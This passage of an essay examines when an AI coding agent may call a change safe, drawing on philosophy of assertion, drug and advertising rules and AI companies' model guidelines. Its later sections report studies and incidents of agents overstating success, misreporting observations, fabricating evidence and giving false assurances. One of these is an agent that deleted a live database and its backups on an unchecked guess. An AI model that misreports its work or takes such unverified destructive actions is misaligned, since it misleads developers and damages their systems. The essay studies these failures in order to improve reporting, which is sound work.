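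Suppose perfect tests of the repository have left a 4.3% chance that a change will break another team's program. Asking the other teams would cost 5 units of time or money and, for simplicity, would reveal any fault early enough to prevent the loss. The expected loss from not asking is the chance of failure multiplied by its cost:

| Change | Cost if it fails | Expected loss without the check | Cost of the check | Better choice |
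|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 10 | 0.043 × 10 = 0.43 | 5 | Skip the check |
| Irreversible | 10,000 | 0.043 × 10,000 = 430 | 5 | Make the check |

The evidence is the same in both rows. The check is worth making when the chance of failure exceeds 5 divided by the cost of failure, which is 50% for the reversible change and 0.05% for the irreversible one. The developer should be at least 99.95% sure that nothing will break before skipping the check on the irreversible change.

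Low stakes can justify going ahead without justifying the claim that nothing will go wrong. If the reversible change had a 40% chance of failing, the expected loss would be 4 units, and releasing the change and repairing any damage would still be the better choice. But an agent that reported "This has no side effects" on those odds would seriously mislead the developer.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses at all. They can state how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever knows the consequences. An agent could do the same by writing, "Eight of our last 200 renamings broke another team's program, and I haven't checked this one." The developer knows whether there is a backup, so she can decide better than the agent can. Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that anyone who states a probability has accepted a hypothesis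 about what the probability is. That is true, but an error in the probability often matters less. Neither decision in the table would change if the chance of failure were 2% or 8%.

Heather Douglas pointed out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists run this risk long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of liver tissue showed tumours, and their decisions affected how dangerous dioxin looked. An agent makes similar decisions when it dismisses a failing test as unrelated or an unfamiliar database connection as noise. If it reports only its final estimate, the developer can't correct for those decisions, however well she knows what harm an error could do.

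### Standards that vary with the conversation

Under Goldberg's norm of assertion, the standard varies with what everyone involved can reasonably take for granted about the hearer's needs and the information available. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, knowledge may be the default standard, but some conversations require only reasonable belief, and others might require certainty.

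On this view, the agent needs better grounds for calling the deletion safe if the developer says, "I'm deleting the old column for good tonight," than if she says she is experimenting on a spare copy. But if there is no backup and she hasn't said so, the standard may not rise, because the agent had no way of knowing. The norm therefore gives developers a reason to say what is at stake and agents a reason to ask.

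These considerations conflict when an agent works in a closed environment. The developer needs to know about other teams' programs, which suggests a high standard, but the agent can't get good information about them, which suggests a low one. The report in Cases B, C and D would fail even a low standard, because the agent has no grounds for a claim about programs outside the repository. A standard the agent could meet would also permit blind guesses. A developer who doesn't know that the environment is closed also can't share the belief that would lower the standard.

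Goldberg connects his norm with Grice's maxim against saying things without adequate evidence, and treats the maxim as part of being cooperative. Benton, in *Gricean Quality*, objects that Grice gave the Quality maxims, which include this one, a special status, since the others apply only if speakers already satisfy them. Benton also asks why "I don't know" remains an acceptable answer in conversations that supposedly require less than knowledge. If a reasonable belief were enough, someone who had one could answer the question. Goldberg's defenders could say that speakers use "I don't know" to warn hearers not to rely on them, which is useful whatever the standard. But they still have to explain why people so consistently mention knowledge when giving this warning.

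Other accounts let the standard vary in different ways. In *Certainty and Assertion*, Vollet argues that assertion requires certainty, and that what counts as certain depends on context while what counts as known does not. On this view, an agent might know that a change is safe but lack the certainty it needs to say so before an irreversible step. In *Science, assertion, and the common ground*, Dethier (2022) uses context to explain why scientists seem entitled to assert some conclusions that the available evidence doesn't justify. This explanation could apply to an agent's claims only if its readers shared the background that makes such assertions acceptable among scientists, and a developer reading a summary usually doesn't.

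### From guessing to guaranteeing

In *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism*, Turri keeps the standard for assertion fixed at knowledge and argues that high stakes change which speech act a speaker performs with the same words. He ranks speech acts by how much credibility the speaker puts at risk. Guessing risks none, conjecturing risks a little, asserting risks more, and guaranteeing and swearing risk a lot. A speaker who risks more credibility must be in a better epistemic position.

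Turri gives the example of a family walking to a letterbox within sight of their house. The wife asks whether the front door is locked, and the husband says it is, because he remembers turning the key and feeling it click. When she suggests he might be mistaken, he repeats, "It's locked." In a second version, they are leaving for a week's holiday after a series of burglaries. She reminds him that the bolt sometimes clicks without locking, and asks again. This time he says, "I think it's locked, but I'd better go back and check."

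Contextualists about the word "know" would say that the husband no longer counts as knowing. Turri thinks he may still know, but that repeating "It's locked" would now be a guarantee, because his wife has made it clear that she wants more than an ordinary assertion. Similarly, a developer might tell an agent that there is no backup and ask, "Are you sure it's safe?" If the agent simply answers "It's safe", it has arguably guaranteed that the action is safe.

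Turri, in *Knowledge Guaranteed*, proposes that a speaker may guarantee something only if she knows that she knows it. This also explains why "I know that it's safe" can sound like a guarantee:

1. Someone who says "I know that p" asserts that she knows p.
2. A speaker represents herself as knowing whatever she asserts.
3. So she represents herself as knowing that she knows p.
4. That is what a speaker needs in order to guarantee p, so she represents herself as entitled to guarantee it.

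In Case A, the agent has a complete record of the programs that read the column. Suppose the database's administrator gave it the record, and it has no idea how he compiled it. If the record is reliable, the agent may know that the change is safe and, under this proposal, be entitled to assert it. But the agent may not know that it knows, and then it shouldn't guarantee that the change is safe. In Cases B and C, the agent can't properly assert or guarantee this under Turri's rules.

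Some of Turri's later experiments complicate the idea that a guarantee is a separate act with a stricter standard. *Assertion and Assurance* (Turri 2014) describes one in which 80 people read about Jeff, who tells Sally that they will arrive by five o'clock. Half of them read a version in which he adds, "I assure you." Both groups tended to agree that Jeff might change his mind, depending on how things went, and the added words made no significant difference. Turri suggested that assuring may just be a way of asserting, suited to an anxious hearer. That fits less well with a separate standard for assurances, though the experiment didn't ask what evidence Jeff needed.

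Another of these experiments concerned who may complain about a bad assurance. Sally assured Jeff that a company was the best investment, while Penelope listened from the next room. When Jeff invested and lost his money, 60% of participants thought he could blame Sally for being wrong. When Penelope invested and lost hers, only 15% thought she could. Like Penelope, a developer who finds an agent's assurance in a project's history months later is not the person it was given to. But Penelope overheard a private conversation, whereas people keep a project's history so that later developers can rely on it.

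### Recommending an action

An agent might also say, "You can release this tonight," which is a claim about what to do. Maitra and Weatherson argue in *Assertion, Knowledge and Action* that such claims are an exception to the knowledge norm. In their example, Raj, who runs a small business beside a river, carefully works out the chance of a flood, the damage it would do and the price of insurance, and concludes that he and his partner Nik should buy insurance. This is the right decision on their evidence, but only just, so Raj could easily have been wrong and doesn't know that it is right. Even so, if Nik asks whether they should buy insurance, it would be absurd for Raj to say "I don't know" while phoning the insurance agent.

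As it happens, the river won't flood that year. Yet Raj couldn't properly say "The business will not flood", although it is true. To explain the difference, Maitra and Weatherson suggest the Action Rule, under which a speaker may assert something only if she ought to act as though it were true. Here is how it applies to Raj's two claims:

- Acting as if "We should buy insurance" is true simply means buying insurance. That is the right thing to do if the claim is true, so the rule never forbids a true claim of this sort.
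- Acting as if "The business will not flood" is true means, among other things, not buying insurance. On Raj's evidence that would be a mistake, so the rule forbids the claim even though it is true.

The same reasoning applies to the two changes in the table. For the irreversible change, acting as if there are no side effects would mean skipping a check that costs 5 units and saves an expected 430, so the Action Rule forbids saying "This has no side effects", even if it is true. For the reversible change, "You can release this without asking the other teams" may be the right advice, and could remain so even if the billing job then broke, because the advice depends on the odds and costs at the time. But the calculation behind that advice doesn't show that the rule also permits "This has no side effects". A reader who acts as if that is true may also tell the finance team that they needn't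 watch the invoices, or delete the old backup, and the calculation didn't cover either of those actions.

A speaker can properly make a true claim about what to do only if they accept it on the right basis. If Raj had relied on a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, he couldn't properly say that buying insurance was the thing to do, even if it was. Similarly, if the agent in Cases B and C hasn't seen the company's record of past renamings and doesn't know how bad a failure would be, it hasn't worked out that releasing the change is worth the risk, so even "You can release this tonight" lacks a proper basis.

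Maitra and Weatherson also ask what else a speaker in this position could say. In their main example, a prime minister has to end a speech by announcing that the thing to do is to go to war. The decision is right, but so close that she doesn't know it is right, and "It seems to me that we should go to war" would be a feeble ending. Even if this argument works for prime ministers, it gives little help to a coding agent, because nobody minds if a technical report ends by listing what its writer didn't check.

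### Carelessness without a special rule

All these proposals assume that assertion has its own norm or family of norms. In *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, Greenberg denies that the usual evidence supports such a norm ("sui generis" means "of its own kind"). He argues that when someone sincerely asserts something and we can fairly criticise her grounds for it, she is acting on her belief that it is true. He adds that people should not act on faulty beliefs, whether they are calling an election, marrying or giving a tourist directions. On this view, an ill-supported assertion is wrong in the same way as other careless acts, and no further rule is needed.

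Greenberg points to negligence law to show that this criticism applies to the act as well as the belief behind it. A court may hold someone liable for acting on an unreasonable belief, but not merely for having one.

Cappelen is more radical. He denies that "assertion" picks out a single kind of act and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks we don't even need the category to explain how we use language. He thinks there are only sayings, and that norms apply to them much as they apply to driving or kissing. How fast a driver may go depends on the road, the weather and her reason for hurrying, and no single rule makes what she does driving. Greenberg notes that Cappelen doesn't share his aim of explaining what makes some assertions wrong. Cappelen doubts that our judgements about assertions are stable enough for one norm to explain.

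Greenberg's account deals easily with stakes. In an example from Jessica Brown, Sally has looked at a timetable and believes that the next train is an express. A slow train would only mildly annoy her, so her evidence is good enough for her to board. Then a stranger says it is crucial that he catch an express. Sally now seems to need better evidence before telling him that this train is one. Brown takes this to show that assertion and action have different standards. Greenberg replies that boarding a train and advising a stranger are different acts, and that more depends on the advice.

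The agent's renaming of the column and its report differ in a similar way. If the agent lacked adequate grounds for treating the column as unused elsewhere, then on Greenberg's account it may have been careless both in renaming the column and in calling the change safe. A more modest report would correct only the second fault. But if the renaming was easy to reverse, going ahead may have been reasonable, and only the report would have been careless.

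The verdict on Cases B and C mostly does not depend on whether assertion has a special norm. Greenberg deliberately leaves open what makes a belief faulty. If only false beliefs are faulty, the agent did nothing wrong in either case, as under the truth norm. If unjustified beliefs are faulty, the agent was careless in both, as under a justification norm. We still have to choose between truth, justification and knowledge, but now for actions in general.

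But the dispute could make a difference when very little is at stake. Under a fixed norm of assertion, an unsupported claim breaks the rule even if it is about a program that nobody uses. If the only fault is carelessness, we can ask how much harm the claim risked, which will sometimes be almost none. David Sosa, whom Benton quotes, thinks it is already a problem to risk giving someone a false belief, no matter how one does it. The agent took that risk in Cases B and C, although the developer ended up believing something true.

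Greenberg's explanation is also harder to apply to an AI agent than a justification norm based only on the speaker's grounds, because it requires the speaker to act on a belief. If the agent has no belief about other teams' programs, it can't be acting on a faulty one. The developer does have a belief, however, and whether or not the agent has any, she is careless if she releases an irreversible change because of a report she has reason to distrust.

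### Rules for medicines, advertisements and models

Professions and companies can regulate claims of safety before philosophers agree on the norms of assertion. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) and the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) have codes on how drug companies may promote medicines. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave.

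| Rule | What it requires | Closest philosophical norm | Does truth excuse a claim made without support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABPI and EFPIA codes | Qualify the word "safe"; never say that a medicine has no side effects | None exactly, but stricter in effect than the knowledge norm | No |
| FTC's "reasonable basis" doctrine | Have adequate support before making an objective claim | A justification norm that varies with the stakes | No |
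| OpenAI's Model Spec | Don't mislead; express uncertainty; control and communicate side effects | The belief norm with elements of a justification norm | Not clearly |
| Anthropic's constitution | Sincerely assert only what you believe, with confidence that fits the evidence | The belief norm combined with a justification norm | No |

The pharmaceutical codes have long forbidden companies to call a medicine "safe" without qualification. They also forbid the claim that a medicine has no side effects (adverse reactions, in the British code). The British code extends the restriction on "safe" to phrases such as "proven safety". These rules apply however much evidence a company has, so a company could break them with a claim it knew to be true.

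Such strictness makes sense for medicines because no trial can include every future patient. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, the chance that none of the 3,000 patients in a trial will have it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rarer side effect could easily go unnoticed. A flat ban would be harder to defend for coding agents, since a database can have a complete list of the programs that use it. Requiring agents to qualify "safe" would suit this case better, because a developer who reads "safe for every program in this repository" knows which programs the claim covers.

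The FTC's doctrine comes from a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment that Pfizer had advertised as anaesthetising the nerves in sunburned skin. The Commission held that making such a claim without a reasonable basis is unfair, reasoning that a manufacturer can test a product far more cheaply than each customer can. An agent is often in the manufacturer's position, since it already has the information about what it opened and ran, which the developer would have to reconstruct from the record.

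Under the Commission's 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, the amount of support a claim needs depends on factors including the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting more evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. This is close to the calculation for the two database changes. Under the same statement, an objective claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, so an unsupported advertisement can deceive people even if the product works. Weiner makes a similar point about true assertions that mislead people about the speaker's grounds.

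Under the doctrine, the advertiser must have the support before the advertisement appears. Later evidence may persuade the Commission not to bring a case or to issue a narrower order, but the advertiser has still broken the law. The doctrine doesn't cover an agent's summary for its user, but a software team could adopt the same rule. Suppose the developer in Case C asks the other teams after reading the report and learns that none of them ever used the column. She now has good reason to believe the claim, but the agent had no reasonable basis for it when it wrote the report.

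Under the section on side effects in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should look for easy ways to avoid effects that are hard to reverse, such as making a backup, and should communicate with the people concerned when a plan carries a significant risk of harm. This is mainly a rule about acting. An agent that has never considered the billing job sees no risk to report, so whether it may write "This has no side effects" depends on the rules about honesty and uncertainty.

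Under those rules, models should not lie or deliberately withhold important information. They should express uncertainty when it ought to affect what the user does, and be more cautious when an error could have serious consequences. The Model Spec also ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, the agent's report is the best possible outcome in Cases B and C and the worst in Case D, much as the truth norm implies. The agent can't use the ranking to choose which report to write, because it doesn't know which case it is in. It would also need to know how much worse a confident error is than an unnecessary hedge, which depends on the stakes.

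Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, have uncertainty that fits the evidence, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. An agent that had never considered other teams' programs might be completely confident that a change had no side effects. Its report would be sincere and would accurately convey its confidence, but that confidence would not fit its evidence. The report would therefore fall short in Cases B and C, even though it was true.

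Under the constitution, Claude also should not create false impressions with technically true statements. That would apply to an agent that wrote "This has no side effects" to make the developer think it had checked every program, but less clearly to one that was careless. The constitution also compares Claude with a conscientious professional, who is honest about what she did and did not do. This standard covers the careless agent better. In Cases B, C and D, it would mean telling the developer that nobody has checked the programs outside the repository.

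## What AI models and agents do in practice

Models may or may not follow written rules for reporting their work. Researchers can check by comparing an agent's report with the record of what it opened, changed and ran. They can also ask models what they would expect a speaker to say, but the answers are weaker evidence of how the models themselves report.

### What models expect a speaker to say

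Zheng and colleagues put such questions to Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven models from the Qwen, Gemma and K2 families. They described Robin, the speaker in their worksheet example, in 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence she had, what she believed and what she was doing with her words. For each situation, a model rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each of four things: that a gate, say, is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, or that it is closed but she doesn't believe it. They repeated this with 50 claims and compared the ratings with what a belief norm and a justification norm would allow.

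The two norms conflict when Robin's belief goes against her evidence. Suppose inspections show that a glass walkway is safe, but the drop frightens her into believing that it isn't. A justification norm allows her to say that it is safe, while a belief norm allows her to say that it isn't. The researchers ran each model with and without a stage of written reasoning, and in 23 of the 24 resulting set-ups, the model treated "It isn't safe" as something Robin could say. In such cases, the smallest Qwen model gave an average of 64% of its total rating to the statement that matched her belief and 5% to the one that matched her evidence.

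Over all 12 situations, the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models came closest to the belief norm. The K2 models fitted both norms equally well when they reasoned first.

These results don't show which norm, if any, governs the models' own reports. The models rated how likely Robin was to say something, not whether it would be proper for her to say it. The two can differ, just as most drivers on a road may exceed the speed limit. Robin is also a person, and a model could accurately predict how people talk while writing its own reports in whatever way its training rewarded.

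The models also had to infer Robin's situation from her words. In 20 of the 24 set-ups, a model's answers about "It is closed, but I don't believe that" conflicted at least once with its own ratings of what she would say. A model that applies different standards to a speaker and her listener may well apply another to its own summaries.

None of the 12 situations resembles Case B or Case C, where the agent's claim is true but its evidence covers only one repository. Robin never has a true belief based on limited evidence. In the situation where she has no evidence, she also has no opinion, and no model predicted that she would make the claim. The smallest Qwen model gave 89% of its rating to "I don't know". A coding agent that has never looked outside its repository also has no evidence about other teams' programs, but it may still write "no side effects".

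### Checking reports against the record

Yang and colleagues randomly picked 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions that developers chose to log publicly. They took one report from each session where they could, which left 435 after they excluded reports that were out of scope or hard to classify. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool output, and another checked the labels. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 of those had three or more. The researchers present this as a description of their sample, since developers who publish their logs may not be typical, and their projects may not be either.

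To see what kinds of claim go wrong, they used a separate collection of disputes. It came from an analysis by Tang and colleagues of problems that developers had raised with agents, including claims of actions never performed, success never achieved and coverage that the work didn't have. According to Yang and colleagues, that analysis also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems over time. They kept the disputes in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported, and they were able to classify 339 claims:

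| Category | Claims | Share | Example of what an agent said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The user would now see all the serious findings, although the search page still asked for only 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | There were 14 pending tasks, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | A tool prints no closing message in a trial run, although it does |
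| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A fix was part of a change that had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories. The 69.3% is a share of claims that users had disputed, so it doesn't mean that most reports overstate success.

The most common fault in that category was overstating completeness, which accounted for 110 of all 339 claims (32.4%). These come closest to blanket claims because the agent says something about the whole task that is true of only part of it. In one session, the user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, the project built successfully, and the agent reported, "All changes are in place." But the same page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and these still used plain text boxes.

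### A test with a stand-in

An agent can have real evidence and still claim much more than it supports. In another of these sessions, a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode had been hanging at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it in isolation with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. After the test passed in 19 milliseconds, the agent reported that the plugin should "start normally" and assured the user that it wouldn't hang. The plugin hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

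The agent's reasoning needed a premise that it hadn't established:

1. The rebuilt plugin starts with the mock client.
2. Nothing in OpenCode's real services will stop it from starting.
3. So the plugin will start in OpenCode.

The test supports only line 1. It was good evidence that the plugin's own startup code ran. But if the fault lay in how the plugin worked with the real services, the pass was no evidence that the agent had fixed it, because the test would have passed either way. Passing the repository's tests is likewise no evidence about a billing job. Yang and colleagues suggest a report that keeps this result and adds that startup in OpenCode remains to be checked.

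The agent wrote "should" and asked the user to try again, so it was not claiming certainty. Yang and colleagues still count the claim as unfaithful because the closing assurance went further than a suggestion to try something. If the second attempt had worked, the agent would have had the same grounds for its report, and the report would have been true, as in Cases B and C. The user would have had nothing to dispute, so the claim would not have entered the collection.

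Sometimes an agent's evidence is about the wrong version of the software. In a different session, an agent sent out a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it came from an older version, and the version with the fix hadn't started yet.

### Claims that nobody tested

Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful only if there is evidence against it or it goes beyond the record in an identifiable way. It isn't enough that the agent didn't test the claim. This rule is sensible, because tests aren't the only kind of evidence. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake in a programmer's comment can say, without testing it, that the program will behave as before, because the computer ignores comments.

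A disagreement in the study shows what the rule allows. An agent reported that the command "npm install", which installs the packages a JavaScript project needs, had created the file package-lock.json. The record showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded in the same folder, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file. FaithDetector, an automatic checker the researchers built with GPT-6 Astra, rejected it because no later check had confirmed that the file was there.

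The annotators seem to be right. If the installation had succeeded but the file were missing, there would have to be an explanation, such as a setting that prevents the command from creating it. The agent therefore had what Smith calls normic support. It could rely on the fact that the command normally creates the file, and it claimed nothing beyond that. An agent that says renaming a column won't affect any other team usually has no such regularity to rely on.

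FaithDetector generally agreed well with the annotators. It flagged 87% of the claims they had labelled unfaithful, compared with 60% when the researchers simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims. Of the claims it flagged, the annotators had labelled about 91% unfaithful. But these figures measure agreement with human labels, so if the annotators were too lenient about unsupported blanket claims, a checker that matched them perfectly would be too lenient as well.

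### False assurances and a guess about scope

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 reports that developers had filed about AI coding tools in public bug trackers, and confirmed 547 safety failures that happened during ordinary work. They labelled 50 of them "false assurance", meaning the agent presented a flawed, unsafe or unverified solution so confidently that it discouraged the user from checking. For example, one agent described code as ready for production although it had introduced 16 serious weaknesses that would let attackers insert their own commands into database queries.

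They also labelled 86 incidents as "deception", where an agent claimed without evidence to have done or investigated something, and 53 as "fabrication", where it also produced fake evidence such as an invented log. An incident can have several labels, so we can't add these numbers together. The labels describe what the agent wrote, not what it intended. The 50 cases are about 9% of the confirmed failures, not of all reports by agents, so they don't show how often agents give false assurances.

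An agent can also act on a mistaken assumption about scope without stating it. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, found mismatched credentials during a routine task. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

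When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" (staging is a separate copy of a system where developers try things out). It added that it hadn't read the provider's documentation or checked whether other environments used the same volume. If it had told Crane beforehand, "This affects only staging," that claim, like the report in Case D, would have been false and made without evidence about the part of the environment that was damaged. The agent could also have avoided the mistake by checking first.

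The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent wrote it after the event, when asked what had gone wrong, and a language model can produce a plausible confession even if it doesn't describe what led to the action. The rest of the story comes from the founder, who also admits to a wrong assumption, since he didn't know that the access token the agent used could delete volumes. In ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*, he says that three months of reservations were gone, but Financial Express reports that he later confirmed the data had been recovered.

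### Reports that admit failure

Agents can also report that they have failed or got stuck. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents written requirements and asked them to build or improve other AI agents. They then compared the coding agents' final reports with those agents' own files and records. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on building an agent from scratch and 3 of 19 on improving a working agent. All nine claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

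As expected, admissions of failure held up better, because such a report leaves out the claim that is most likely to be false. Its other claims may still be unsupported. An agent could admit that one feature doesn't work and add, with no evidence, that the rest of the system is unaffected.

The number of contradicted reports is also a poor measure of the quality of the work. Across 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the average score was 11.2 out of 100, and 20 attempts scored zero. The coding agents may have admitted this in some of their reports. But a coding agent could see its results on only two example cases per task, while the final score came from six hidden ones. In 11 attempts, the coding agent scored at least 90 on the examples, but the agents it had built averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. If a coding agent had concluded from its example results that the work was complete,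 those results wouldn't have contradicted it, even though it would have been judging the whole requirement from two examples.

Agents built by coding agents can overclaim too. Wang and colleagues also asked coding agents to add features to existing products, and in 13 of the 33 attempts that produced something to test, the resulting agent reported outcomes that conflicted with its own logs or stored data. One declared its run complete on every hidden case, although it had left four of the five required kinds of output empty.

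Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied what agents report when they can't finish. They took repair tasks that agents could normally solve and added obstacles, such as source files that the agent couldn't edit or test files that it couldn't read. An agent could always submit its work marked as unverified. On one side of the comparison, it also had a tool for handing the problem to a human, with a form for describing what had happened and instructions on when to use it. When the obstacle prevented only testing, these additions raised by 14.7 percentage points the share of final reports that named the obstacle and cited what the agent had observed. Operators can apparently get more informative reports by giving agents an acceptable way to say that they couldn't finish or check something.

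A language model then judged 3,149 of the forms, which Chen and colleagues call tickets. It rated 99.7% as fully describing the obstacle, but 35.7% as giving an incomplete account of the agent's own progress, which includes what the agent had changed, what remained to be done and what it had verified. The judge saw only the task and the ticket, so it could check whether the agent had reported what it verified, but not whether the report was true. An agent that falsely wrote "All existing tests pass" might therefore have received full marks on this point.

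### Why true but unsupported claims are hard to count

Disputes and bug reports mostly identify bad claims after something has gone wrong. In Cases B and C nothing goes wrong, so the developer has no reason to complain. Al Hasan and Biswas's definition of false assurance includes confident claims about unverified solutions, which might be true. But hardly anyone files a bug report about an agent's unjustified confidence when the change worked.

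Harm can go unnoticed for a long time. In one reported incident, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small set of data. The agent chose an expensive database and duplicated other services without warning. The developer noticed six months later, when a bill for $2,400 arrived. A study covering only the first few weeks would have counted this job as a success.

A count of complaints could miss most unsupported claims. Suppose an agent made the company's last 200 renamings, checked only the repository each time and always reported "no side effects", but eight of the renamings broke another team's program. Complaints would reveal at most eight false reports, or 4%. Under a justification norm, all 200 reports were improper if the agent had no other evidence.

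The sample of 435 reports has less of this bias, because Yang and colleagues chose the sessions at random and could label a claim unfaithful for going beyond the record even if it was true. They may therefore have found some claims like those in Cases B and C. But they left a claim unresolved when the evidence needed to judge it was unavailable, and unresolved claims don't add to the 37.24%. A claim about programs that the session never touched could easily be left unresolved. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that in a large organisation's code neither the agent nor the human reviewer inspects the whole system. The evidence a reviewer needs is missing unless the surrounding system records it, and an annotator with only the session's log has even less to judge from.

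An agent's claims about its own work are easier to check than its claims about an action's effects. Smyth and colleagues could therefore count false claims of a complete review without knowing whether the skipped files contained a problem. Their method would also work for "I checked every program that reads this column", but not for "This has no side effects".

Researchers could measure unsupported claims more directly by constructing Cases C and D. They could give an agent the same repository and tests in every run, and in half of the runs add a program, hidden from the agent, that reads the column. If the agent couldn't detect the difference, it should make blanket claims about equally often in both halves. The claims in the half without the hidden program would be true but just as unsupported as those in the other half, and researchers could find them without waiting for a complaint or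 failure.

A score that counted only unsupported claims would reward agents for saying as little as possible. Yang and colleagues propose comparing three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. For the renamed column, the overcautious report might be "I changed some files, but I can't promise that anything works." The agent had good evidence that it had updated every reference in the repository and that the tests had passed, but a developer wouldn't learn either fact from this report.
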